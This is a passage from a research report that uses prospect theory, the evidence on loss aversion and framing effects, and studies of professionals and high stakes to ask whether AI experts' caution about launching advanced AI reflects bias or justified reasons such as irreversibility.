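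Häggström's other objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the risk of launching superintelligence, even if it would lengthen the average life. A better estimate of life expectancy can't answer this objection, because the dispute is about who has the right to decide.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a fuller moral view. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means that the 97% figure is not an overall recommendation.

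### When the verdict depends on the forecaster

Disagreement about probabilities can matter as much as disagreement about values. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also help people engineer deadly viruses sooner. The study covers these biological dangers but not the risk from AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system drive most AI progress.

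If science has no chance of ending civilisation, its benefits outweigh its dangers as long as those dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly death rate. For today's population, that is roughly 12 million extra deaths a year. The XPT forecasts imply a substantially smaller increase, so even terrible pandemics don't outweigh the benefits of faster science if they stop short of ending civilisation.

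The risk of extinction can overturn the case for speeding up science. Clancy calculates that the domain experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, a person who accepts the experts' forecasts should oppose speeding up science if they think humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. For a person who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is roughly 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone with the same values who trusts the domain experts could reasonably decide the opposite.

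### Reasons to weight catastrophe heavily

Irreversibility, the declining value of extra wealth and concern for future generations can each justify giving a possible catastrophe much more weight than an equally likely success. An expert who does this may seem loss-averse, but none of these reasons requires measuring gains and losses from a reference point, as loss aversion does. These reasons depend on the outcomes themselves, so they can't explain why an expert would change their mind when someone describes the same outcomes differently.

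Irreversibility matters when waiting can bring new information. Suppose that launching an AI system now has a 90% chance of gaining 100 units of welfare and a 10% chance of permanently losing 500. The expected value of launching now is 90 − 50 = 40. Waiting a year would shrink the gain to 90 but reveal whether the system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would not be launched, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 90 = 81. Someone who gives gains and losses equal weight should therefore wait.

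If people could undo the harm after losing only 20 units, launching now would be worth 90 − 2 = 88, and waiting would be a mistake. Jones cites a 2023 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that partly irreversible costs can make it best to delay adopting a technology like AI. But delay can also do permanent harm, because people who die waiting for a cure don't benefit when it arrives. For this reason, Bostrom favours short pauses and safety tests that could allow an earlier launch.

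Extra wealth adds less utility as people get richer, so extinction can lose much more than growth gains, even when there is nothing to learn by waiting. In Jones's model with γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, while extinction lowers it from 6 to 0, a loss 12 times the gain. Any extinction risk above about 7.7% is therefore too high a risk to take for doubling the world's consumption, and someone who refuses a 10% risk is maximising expected utility.

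Poorer people could reasonably accept more risk, because extra consumption improves their lives more. AI researchers with comfortable salaries may therefore be more cautious than much of the world, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Clancy also explains that, in standard models, societies put a larger share of their effort into safety as they get richer. The share of research spending that goes to health has risen, which fits this prediction, but the evidence is only correlational.

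For people who value future generations, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because nobody would be born afterwards. The economist Tyler Cowen gives extinction special weight in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019). He would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the galaxy and a 49% chance of losing it all. The bet raises expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), but a civilisation that took it ten times would have about a 1-in-840 chance of surviving.

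*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this extra weight and the idea that extinction calls for a different framework from other policy questions. Even for those who accept it, the extra weight applies mainly to extinction, not to every AI catastrophe. The XPT's domain experts thought AI was only a quarter as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as to cause a catastrophe, so about three-quarters of the risk they saw was of disasters that would leave survivors.

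## Loss aversion and gain-loss framing in laboratory experiments

Prospect theory is the best-known account of why people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people value changes from a reference point rather than final states, and that they don't weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they extended the theory and estimated its parameters from an experiment. With those estimates we can calculate how someone who fits the theory would respond to the kind of bet many AI researchers describe, with a large chance of a gain and a small chance of a much larger loss.

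### The value and weighting functions

In the theory, a person first frames a choice, which includes settling on a reference point, and then values the possible gains and losses. The 1992 estimates give this value function:

- For a gain of x: v = x^0.88
- For a loss of x: v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ, and means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional dollar gained or lost count slightly less than the one before, so a loss ten times as large counts only about 7.6 times as much.

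Probability weighting is the other part of the theory. People treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these exponents, a 5% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.111, more than double its probability, and a 95% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.793. The two weights don't have to add up to 1.

The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, which is more than the expected loss of $5. But a 95% chance of losing $100 was only as bad as a certain loss of $84, which is less than the expected loss of $95. Students tended to avoid risk when a loss was unlikely and to gamble when it was likely.

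Tversky and Kahneman also tested loss aversion. Before accepting an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. In another test, students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss rose by $30, to $50, the possible win had to rise by $62 to make up for it. When the researchers added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose, a $30 cut to the smaller prize required only $29 more on the larger one.

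This is better evidence for reference points than a refusal to bet is, because someone who cared only about total wealth would have little reason to respond so differently after a $70 change.

### The largest acceptable loss

If a project has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing L units, a person who decides by expected value will accept it as long as L is less than 19.

With the 1992 estimates, the calculation for someone who measures from today's world is:

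1. The gain is worth 0.793 × 1^0.88 = 0.793.
2. The loss is worth −0.111 × 2.25 × L^0.88, or about −0.251 × L^0.88.
3. The two balance when L^0.88 = 0.793 / 0.251, or about 3.16.
4. L is therefore 3.16^(1/0.88), or about 3.7.

This person turns the project down once the loss is more than 3.7 times the gain. They would reject a project with a loss of 4 units, although its expected value is a gain of 0.75 units.

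Loss aversion explains only part of the drop from 19 to 3.7. If λ is 1, so that losses and gains count equally, and everything else stays the same, the limit rises only to 9.3. Loss aversion without weighting or curvature would give a limit of 8.4. So an expert who refuses a project whose potential loss is six times the gain might be loss-averse, or might just be overweighting a 5% probability.

Applying the formula to much rarer events would be risky. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and their gambles involved at most $400. The formula gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%, which means people would accept a loss of up to 14 times the gain, compared with 99 times under expected value. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, and someone who ignores a 1%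 risk will accept any loss. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether people will be too cautious or too reckless about forecasts like the LEAP median of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

### When people already count on the benefits

The limit of 3.7 depends on measuring gains and losses from today's world. Suppose another person already expects AI's benefits and measures from that future instead. To them, turning the project down feels like a certain loss of 1 unit. Accepting it brings a 95% chance of no change from what they expected and a 5% chance of losing L + 1 units, because a disaster would also take away the expected benefit.

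The calculation becomes:

1. Declining is worth −2.25 × 1^0.88 = −2.25.
2. Accepting is worth −0.111 × 2.25 × (L + 1)^0.88.
3. The 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels, so the two balance when (L + 1)^0.88 = 1 / 0.111, or about 9.
4. L + 1 is therefore about 12.1, and L is about 11.1.

The largest acceptable loss has tripled, although the probabilities and final outcomes are the same. Loss aversion no longer makes any difference, because every outcome except the expected one is a loss.

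A third person might be so sure of a disaster that they use it as their reference point and count any better outcome as a gain. The table compares all three.

| Reference point | If they decline | If the project succeeds (95%) | If it fails (5%) | Largest acceptable L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 0 | +1 | −L | 3.7 |
| A future with AI's benefits | −1 | 0 | −(L + 1) | 11.1 |
| The disaster | +L | +(L + 1) | 0 | 3.3 |

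Expected value gives a limit of 19 in every row. The person who uses the disaster as the reference point is the most cautious because declining keeps a guaranteed gain, and the theory gives extra weight to certainty.

Two experts could therefore agree on every probability and outcome, have the same λ, and still disagree about a project with a loss eight times the gain. This could easily happen with AI, since an expert who already counts on the fall in disease deaths that LEAP forecasts for rapid progress may see slower progress as lives lost, while one who compares outcomes with today's may see the lives saved as a gain. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition also encourages readers to count existing deaths as losses from waiting.

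It's unclear when a hope becomes a reference point. An expert can forecast a cure without feeling they already have it, but the calculation above assumes they fully expect it. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice. This is a serious gap for anyone applying their work to AI, because they could explain either support for a project or opposition to it by choosing a convenient reference point afterwards.

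### The "Asian disease" problem

The most famous framing experiment is about saving lives. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe, participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease that will probably kill 600 people. They have to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people saw these descriptions:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
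- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Of this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B. Another group, of 155 people, saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will.

Only 22% chose C and 78% chose D, even though C is the same as A and D is the same as B. Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to deaths.

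This reversal comes from the curvature of the value function and from probability weighting, though people often cite it as evidence of loss aversion. One group compares only gains and the other only losses, so λ cancels, as it did for the person who already expected AI's benefits. If certainly saving 200 people has a value of 1, the 1992 estimates give the gamble a value of 0.88, so people should prefer the certain option. In the other version, if 400 certain deaths have a value of −1, the gamble's value is −0.81, so people should prefer to gamble.

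The descriptions don't match exactly, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some participants may have assumed that a few of them would survive too. For those participants, A was better than C, so changing their answer was not a mistake.

The effect has held up well. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants and again found the reversal, though it was only about half as strong as in the original.

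An AI survey could easily have the same problem. "Faster progress would save a million lives" and "slower progress would let a million people die" describe the same difference. If experts respond as the participants in these studies did, a question about deaths will make them more willing to gamble to avoid those deaths. But the effect is on choices between options, so it doesn't show that the wording would change their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

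The wider theory has also replicated well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the choices from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The results replicated for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between choices that the theory rests on, although some effects were weaker.

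However, this success doesn't confirm that losses count about twice as much as gains. Ruggeri and colleagues list six patterns that the original choices demonstrated, including a preference for certainty and the overweighting of small probabilities, but loss aversion is not one of them. They also found that countries differed and individuals were inconsistent, so a pattern that describes a large group may not predict a particular expert's choices well.

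### How strong loss aversion is

For decades, researchers used the 1992 figure of 2.25 for the loss aversion coefficient, λ, although it was the median estimate from only 25 students. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 papers published between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10.

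That range reflects uncertainty about the average, not variation among people or studies. In the 2021 version of the paper, the individual estimates run from 0.04 to 23.46, and the middle half fall between 1.34 and 2.375. About 94% are above 1, where losses and gains count equally. The more precise estimates cluster between 1 and 2, which suggests that many of the highest figures are noise.

A few very loss-averse people can raise a study's average. In 85 cases where researchers calculated both the mean and the median of their participants' loss-aversion coefficients, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. In some student samples, about a quarter of people give gains more weight than losses.

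Brown and colleagues found few study features that were strongly related to the results, but the studies have a lot in common. Most measured loss aversion with money, and about three-quarters of the estimates used zero as the reference point. Only about 3% used what participants expected to get, which is the reference point that matters for someone who already counts on AI's benefits.

In 2018, David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains. Many of the usual examples involve people keeping what they have, which might come from inertia rather than loss aversion. In 2019, the psychologist Eldad Yechiam argued that people in early studies overweighted very large losses but often not small ones. If this is right, small gambles may be a poor way to study an effect that matters most when the stakes are high.

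Other ways of combining the data have also produced lower estimates. Walasek and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles and found an average λ of 1.31. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, describes a reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data by Yechiam and Zeif, who included only lotteries with gains and losses of the same size and no particular ordering. They found a λ of 1.07, which was not significantly different from equal weighting.

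The size of the amounts could matter because people judge a number partly by comparing it with the others they see. If an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a $20 loss is the worst on offer, while a $20 gain is average. Participants may then appear loss-averse because of the range of amounts they saw. But the lower figure comes from a selected part of the data, so it doesn't show that loss aversion is absent everywhere else.

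The choice of estimate for λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, makes a large difference to the AI gamble. Only λ varies in the table. Curvature and probability weighting stay at their 1992 values, and gains and losses are measured relative to today's world.

| Source of λ | λ | Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 3.7 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 4.3 |
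| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | 6.8 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 8.6 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 9.3 |

Even with the lowest estimate of λ, the limit is far below 19, because people still overweight the 5% risk. The limits are rough, since the studies behind the other values of λ did not all assume the same curvature and weighting. But they suggest that settling the dispute over loss aversion wouldn't be enough to predict how an expert will choose. Changing the reference point raised the limit from 3.7 to 11.1, more than removing loss aversion would raise it.

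### Preferences or mistakes

Whether a funder should allow for loss aversion depends partly on why people show it. There is a case for respecting the preference if people truly care more about losses than about equal gains, but if they are miscalculating, it would be better to help them calculate correctly.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery would pay them the contents of one box chosen at random, while what Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror" would pay them the average of all 100. If 90 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery has a 90% chance of paying $25, and the mirror always pays $22.50.

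The mirror is worth $22.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, yet participants undervalued it by about as much as they undervalued the lottery. Across gambles with only gains or only losses, the distortions that researchers usually attribute to probability weighting were about 97% as strong in the mirrors, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities.

Participants also appeared loss-averse in the mirror tasks. In one task, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other half contained a gain that varied. The mirror pays the average of the boxes for certain, so with a gain of $16 it pays $3, and anyone who declines it gives up that $3. Participants on average still wanted a gain well above $10 before they accepted, and their apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

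People who made larger errors with the mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value in the lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14% of participants showed the usual patterns in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk or loss is a mistake caused by complexity, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

Critics replied that the experiment had confused participants. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn describes a reanalysis he did with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. About 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

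Confusion can produce the same patterns that prospect theory predicts. The correct value of a 10% share of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of a scale from $0 to $25, so a random answer will usually be too high. For a 90% share, the correct value is near the top, so a random answer will usually be too low. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants valued some clearly worse option above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds that this noise could also create the correlation between mirrors and lotteries.

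Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations of the mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their errors with mirrors and lotteries were still strongly correlated. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, so an early wrong answer doesn't mean someone was still confused later.

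Both sides can be right about the numbers, because most people who answered every question correctly may have valued the mirrors properly while a minority made errors large enough to move the mean. That would show that complexity can produce these patterns in some people who seem to understand the task, but not that it explains most of the behaviour in earlier and simpler experiments.

Later evidence has mostly strengthened the critics' case. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects in a test of the mirror method valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Those who avoided this error gave values much closer to the correct ones. Wu also ran a simpler experiment in which people chose between two options, and found that they treated lotteries and mirrors very differently. However, Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly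 identical simple choices for lotteries and mirrors, so the results still conflict.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people notice changes in temperature, and had warned in 1979 that it would lead to choices nobody could justify. In his view, complexity is one cause of loss aversion and probability weighting and does not replace them as explanations. Oprea, replying to the blog, also says that the original paper was not meant to reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

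Economists still have no agreed test for when a choice is a mistake. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses experiments by Bernheim and colleagues (2026) on whether people's uncertainty about their own decisions reliably indicates error. When researchers compared three methods of finding decisions that people could improve, the methods picked out different choices.

An expert who rejects an AI project with a 95% chance of a gain and a 5% chance of a loss five times as large may change their mind on seeing that its expected value is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 times the gain. If they still refuse, they may have a real aversion to the loss, or one of the justified reasons for weighting catastrophe heavily. AI's benefits and risks are also much harder to add up than the contents of 100 boxes, so even experts who understand probability well could make this kind of mistake.

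### The missing experiment on AI experts

No well-known experiment has measured loss aversion in AI experts weighing AI's risks and benefits. AI researchers are not among the groups that Brown and colleagues list in their 2021 version. Nearly half of the 185 studies they counted used people at universities, and another third used the general population. The rest included farmers, children, older people and, in one case, monkeys. In 83% of the studies, the rewards were money, while only two used health. (A few studies did recruit managers or financial professionals.)

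The surveys of AI experts don't fill this gap. The rating scales that Brauner and colleagues used can't match a loss with a gain of the same size, and support for more safety research may reflect a high estimate of the expected harm rather than loss aversion.

A suitable experiment would have to state the probabilities so that experts could not disagree about them. It could tell one randomly chosen group of experts that an AI project has a 95% chance of preventing a million deaths and a 5% chance of causing some larger number, and ask how large that number could be before they would reject the project. A second group would get the same choice, but with the million people's survival as the starting point, so that rejecting the project is described as causing their deaths. A difference between the two groups' limits would show that the reference point matters.

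Even then, one limit per person would not be enough to calculate λ. An expert who accepts losses only up to 3.7 times the gain could have a λ of 2.25 and the same probability weighting as the 1992 students, or no loss aversion and a much stronger tendency to overweight a 5% risk. To tell these apart, the researchers would also have to ask each expert to judge gambles with only gains and gambles with only losses.

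## Whether the laboratory effects hold for experts and high stakes

Without an experiment on AI experts, the closest evidence comes from studies of other professionals and of people playing for large sums. Unlike a student choosing between gambles, someone who advises on AI research knows the subject and usually has time to think and a colleague to consult. The stakes are also far higher, and other people bear most of the consequences. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen the laboratory effects, and researchers have mostly tested them one at a time.

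### Knowing the subject

Physicians often compare treatments by a patient's chance of survival, but their preferences can still depend on whether they read about, say, a 90% chance of living or a 10% chance of dying. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to people who read about the probability of living than to those who read about the probability of dying.

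Surgery also looked better when the researchers gave the results as life expectancy rather than as cumulative probabilities. Similarly, Bostrom counts the benefit of superintelligence in years of life, while LEAP's experts express the danger as a probability of catastrophe. People might find the same gamble more attractive when it is described in years of life than in probabilities. However, the physicians were choosing treatment for an illness they imagined having themselves, and they may be more methodical with real patients.

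Aid officials do work more like a research funder's, since they advise on how to spend public money. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which ran most of Britain's foreign aid. They adapted the "Asian disease" problem to a new disease expected to infect 12,000 people, and asked which of two treatments the health authorities should use. One would save 4,000 people for certain, and the other was a gamble that would save the same number on average.

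Of the 1,314 staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read about deaths. This gap of 43 percentage points is close to the 50 points in the original experiment with students. It hardly changed when the researchers allowed for whether staff had studied economics or development, or worked on health. The survey overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so the problem wasn't remote from their work.

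The two descriptions were not perfectly equivalent, because the version about lives saved did not specify that everyone else would die. Banuri and colleagues think this omission would have made the gamble more popular in that version, narrowing the gap between the two.

Knowing about diseases or aid might protect people less than training in careful argument does. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged two problems, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the options by how many people would be saved and the other by how many would die.

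In the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger for the philosophers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

About 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about loss aversion or framing effects, and 13% claimed expertise in them. Neither group showed a smaller effect than other philosophers, although these comparisons involved fewer people and could have missed a modest difference.

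The experiment also provides some evidence against the psychologist David Mandel's objection that people may read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200. If that were the whole explanation, the wording should have had the same effect in both problems. Instead, the gap narrowed in the second problem, because people's answers moved towards those others gave under the opposite description. This doesn't rule out Mandel's explanation, since people may also have wanted their two answers to match.

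The framing effect would therefore probably be smaller in a survey that shows every AI expert both descriptions than in one that shows each expert only one. The smaller effect would be a poor guide to how experts respond to a real proposal, which usually comes with only one description.

Question order affected specialists too. Participants rated the morality of diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and of pushing or dropping one person into its path to save five. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two acts the same rating when the diversion came first, and 56% did when it came second. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers. Surveys on AI priorities often ask about several risks in a row, so their organisers have good reason to vary the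 order.

Results from other groups don't suggest that expertise provides much protection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more likely to show the framing effect than college students. They also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that found no significant difference in the size of framing effects between groups of participants.

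Still, these problems gave experts little chance to use what they knew. The researchers supplied all the numbers, and a health specialist had no more information about the invented disease than an economist did. An AI researcher judging a real proposal can draw on years of other evidence, so the wording of one sentence may matter less.

### Experience with risky bets

Traders have a lot of practice at winning and losing money. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) expected this to make them less prone to myopic loss aversion, which is loss aversion combined with a habit of judging results over short periods. The researchers recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, including some clerks and exchange employees, and 64 students from the University of Maryland.

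In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how many to bet. Each unit bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 units and a two-thirds chance of being lost, so the expected gain was about 0.17 units. One group learned the result after every round. The other group placed the same bet for three rounds at a time and learned only the combined result.

Seeing the results in threes should make the bet more attractive to a loss-averse person, as a simple calculation without curvature or probability weighting shows:

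- One round is worth 2.5/3 − 2λ/3, which is positive if λ is below 1.25.
- Three rounds together can gain 7.5 units (a 1 in 27 chance), 4 units (6 in 27) or 0.5 units (12 in 27), or lose 3 units (8 in 27). This is worth (37.5 − 24λ)/27, which is positive if λ is below about 1.56.

Someone with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse a single round of the bet but accept three rounds together. The chance of an overall loss falls from 67% to 30%, because one win makes up for two losses.

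The traders bet an average of about 75 units when they saw results three at a time and 45 when they saw every result. The students bet 62.5 and 50.9, so the traders' gap was more than twice as large. When participants later bet the money they had won, the traders risked about 60% of it in one condition and less than 40% in the other. The post *Myopic Loss Aversion* also reports evidence from a field experiment that the effect occurs in professional traders.

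The traders may have been more loss-averse than the students, or more used to judging each bet separately. The lottery can't distinguish between these explanations.

A funder who reviews grants one at a time could make a similar mistake. If most projects fail but a few succeed spectacularly, each failure may discourage further spending even though the whole portfolio is worthwhile. Judging the grants together would help, but this wouldn't work for a gamble on extinction because later successes can't make up for that loss.

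The best evidence that experience reduces such effects comes from field studies that John List published in 2003 and 2004. List studied the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Many economists attribute this to loss aversion, since giving up the object feels like a loss. List found that the effect was much weaker, or absent, among people with a lot of market experience.

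Haigh and List suggest that risky choices may involve a different mental process from riskless ones, which would explain why experience helped in one case but not the other. Alternatively, dealers may never see goods they buy for resale as possessions, so selling them isn't a loss. Experience would then have changed their reference point rather than their λ. A grantmaker who often moves money between programmes might likewise find it easier to close one, but nobody can get the same practice with AI catastrophes.

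### Larger stakes

Participants in ordinary experiments have little to gain from thinking hard, so their mistakes might disappear when more is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn some students 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the median student's monthly income.

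The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the questions, but it clearly improved their answers on only one of six types of task. That task used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. The sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

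One task is particularly relevant to rare dangers. Students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given that:

- 1% of the women screened have cancer;
- 80% of women with cancer test positive;
- 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive.

Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance (8 out of 103) of having cancer. Only 11% of answers to this problem and a similar one about car accidents were roughly correct, rising to 26% when students saw counts of people and a diagram instead of percentages. Likewise, if dangerous AI systems are rare, most alarms from a fairly good safety test will be false.

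Enke and colleagues chose problems with correct answers, so their results don't show how large stakes affect loss aversion. They note that earlier experiments often found dramatic changes in people's preferences when stakes rose. The bonus in their study also rewarded each student for being right, whereas advisers on AI may get almost no personal reward for accuracy even when their advice has enormous consequences for the world.

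A television game show provides evidence on loss aversion at much higher stakes. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In the standard game, each contestant owned one of 26 closed briefcases containing different amounts of money. As contestants opened the other briefcases, they learned which prizes were no longer available, and a "banker" repeatedly offered them a guaranteed sum to stop. Prizes in the Dutch game averaged about €400,000 at the start, and the largest was €5 million.

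The estimated λ was 2.38 for Dutch contestants, close to the 1992 laboratory figure of 2.25, and about 4.5 for German and American contestants. This doesn't necessarily mean Germans and Americans dislike losses twice as much. The researchers had to estimate each group's reference point from the same choices, and a higher reference point requires a higher λ to explain why people accept the banker's offers. Another team studied the British version and found no loss aversion under several plausible reference points.

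The evidence that past events affected contestants' choices is more consistent. A Dutch contestant named Frank saw the average remaining prize fall from €102,006 to €2,508 after opening one briefcase. He later refused a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Across the Dutch games, contestants accepted 31% of offers in ordinary positions, but only 14% after bad luck and 25% after good luck. The German and American games had the same pattern.

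Post and colleagues explain this with a reference point that changes too slowly. Suppose that three people face an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, which is worth €50,000 on average. With the 1992 estimates for loss aversion and curvature, and no probability weighting, they value it as follows:

| Reference point | Certain sum worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| €50,000, the average | €44,169 |
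| €75,000, after losing a chance at larger prizes | €52,255 |
| €25,000, after doing better than expected | €47,745 |

The unlucky person wants more than the average to give up the gamble, because only the top prize would avoid a loss.

Experts' hopes for AI could have a similar effect. A researcher who once expected AI to cure most diseases by 2040, and now thinks this unlikely, may still measure gains and losses against the old forecast. If they respond as the unlucky contestants did, they will be more willing to support a risky project that could restore the original timetable.

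The researchers also ran the game in a classroom to separate the effect of stakes from that of luck. The average prize was about €40 for one group of students and €400 for another. This tenfold increase made little difference. Both groups stopped after 6.9 rounds on average, and the estimates of λ were 2.31 and 2.68.

The contestants' choices were still very different from decisions about AI catastrophe. They knew the odds, played for themselves, risked none of their own money and put no lives at risk. At worst, they went home with almost nothing.

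### Choosing for other people

Research funders mostly spend other people's money on problems that affect other people. Banuri and colleagues cite several studies in which people took more risk on behalf of others than for themselves.

Weaker loss aversion could explain this, if people feel a loss less when it falls on someone else. In the earlier example of a project with a 5% chance of a loss, removing loss aversion raised the largest acceptable loss from 3.7 to 9.3 times the gain.

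But taking more risk for others doesn't prove loss aversion is weaker. People might also care less about the declining value of extra money when the money isn't theirs, or pay less attention to the odds. Gambles with only gains would help tell these explanations apart.

Officials may not behave like people choosing for a stranger in a laboratory. *The Biases of Policymakers*, a conference abstract by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports that aid staff were more averse to risk when making policy decisions. One possible reason is fear of blame. If a programme fails, people can see who approved it, but few notice the benefits that a rejected programme would have brought. An official who fears blame would therefore seem loss-averse even if they gave the public's gains and losses equal weight.

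The effect of gain-loss framing doesn't depend on having a personal stake. The aid officials and philosophers were choosing for strangers, and their answers still changed with the wording. So did the answers of the physicians, who imagined being ill themselves. The problems were too different for us to tell whether the effect is stronger when people choose for themselves or for strangers.

AI experts could die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but many of the possible benefits would go mainly to other people, such as those at risk of malaria. An expert who feels personal losses more keenly than other people's gains might therefore give the danger more weight than someone who expects to benefit from a cure. None of these experiments tested choices that combine a risk to oneself with benefits mainly for others.

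### Time to think and colleagues to consult

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments for and against each option, and to think about how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first life-saving problem rose from 45 to 77 seconds, but the framing effect was no smaller.

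This is a weak test of what happens when experts have to justify a decision. A little over a minute is much less time than a funding panel would take, and participants did not have to write down their reasons or defend them to a critic. The researchers suggest that changing how options are presented, or training people with feedback, might work better than asking them to reflect.

Banuri and colleagues tested the effect of discussion at a retreat for economists from the UK aid department. In the morning, 81 economists answered questions alone. In the afternoon, they discussed the same questions in pairs and answered again. Before the discussion, those who read about deaths were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble than those who read about lives saved. Afterwards, the gap was slightly larger.

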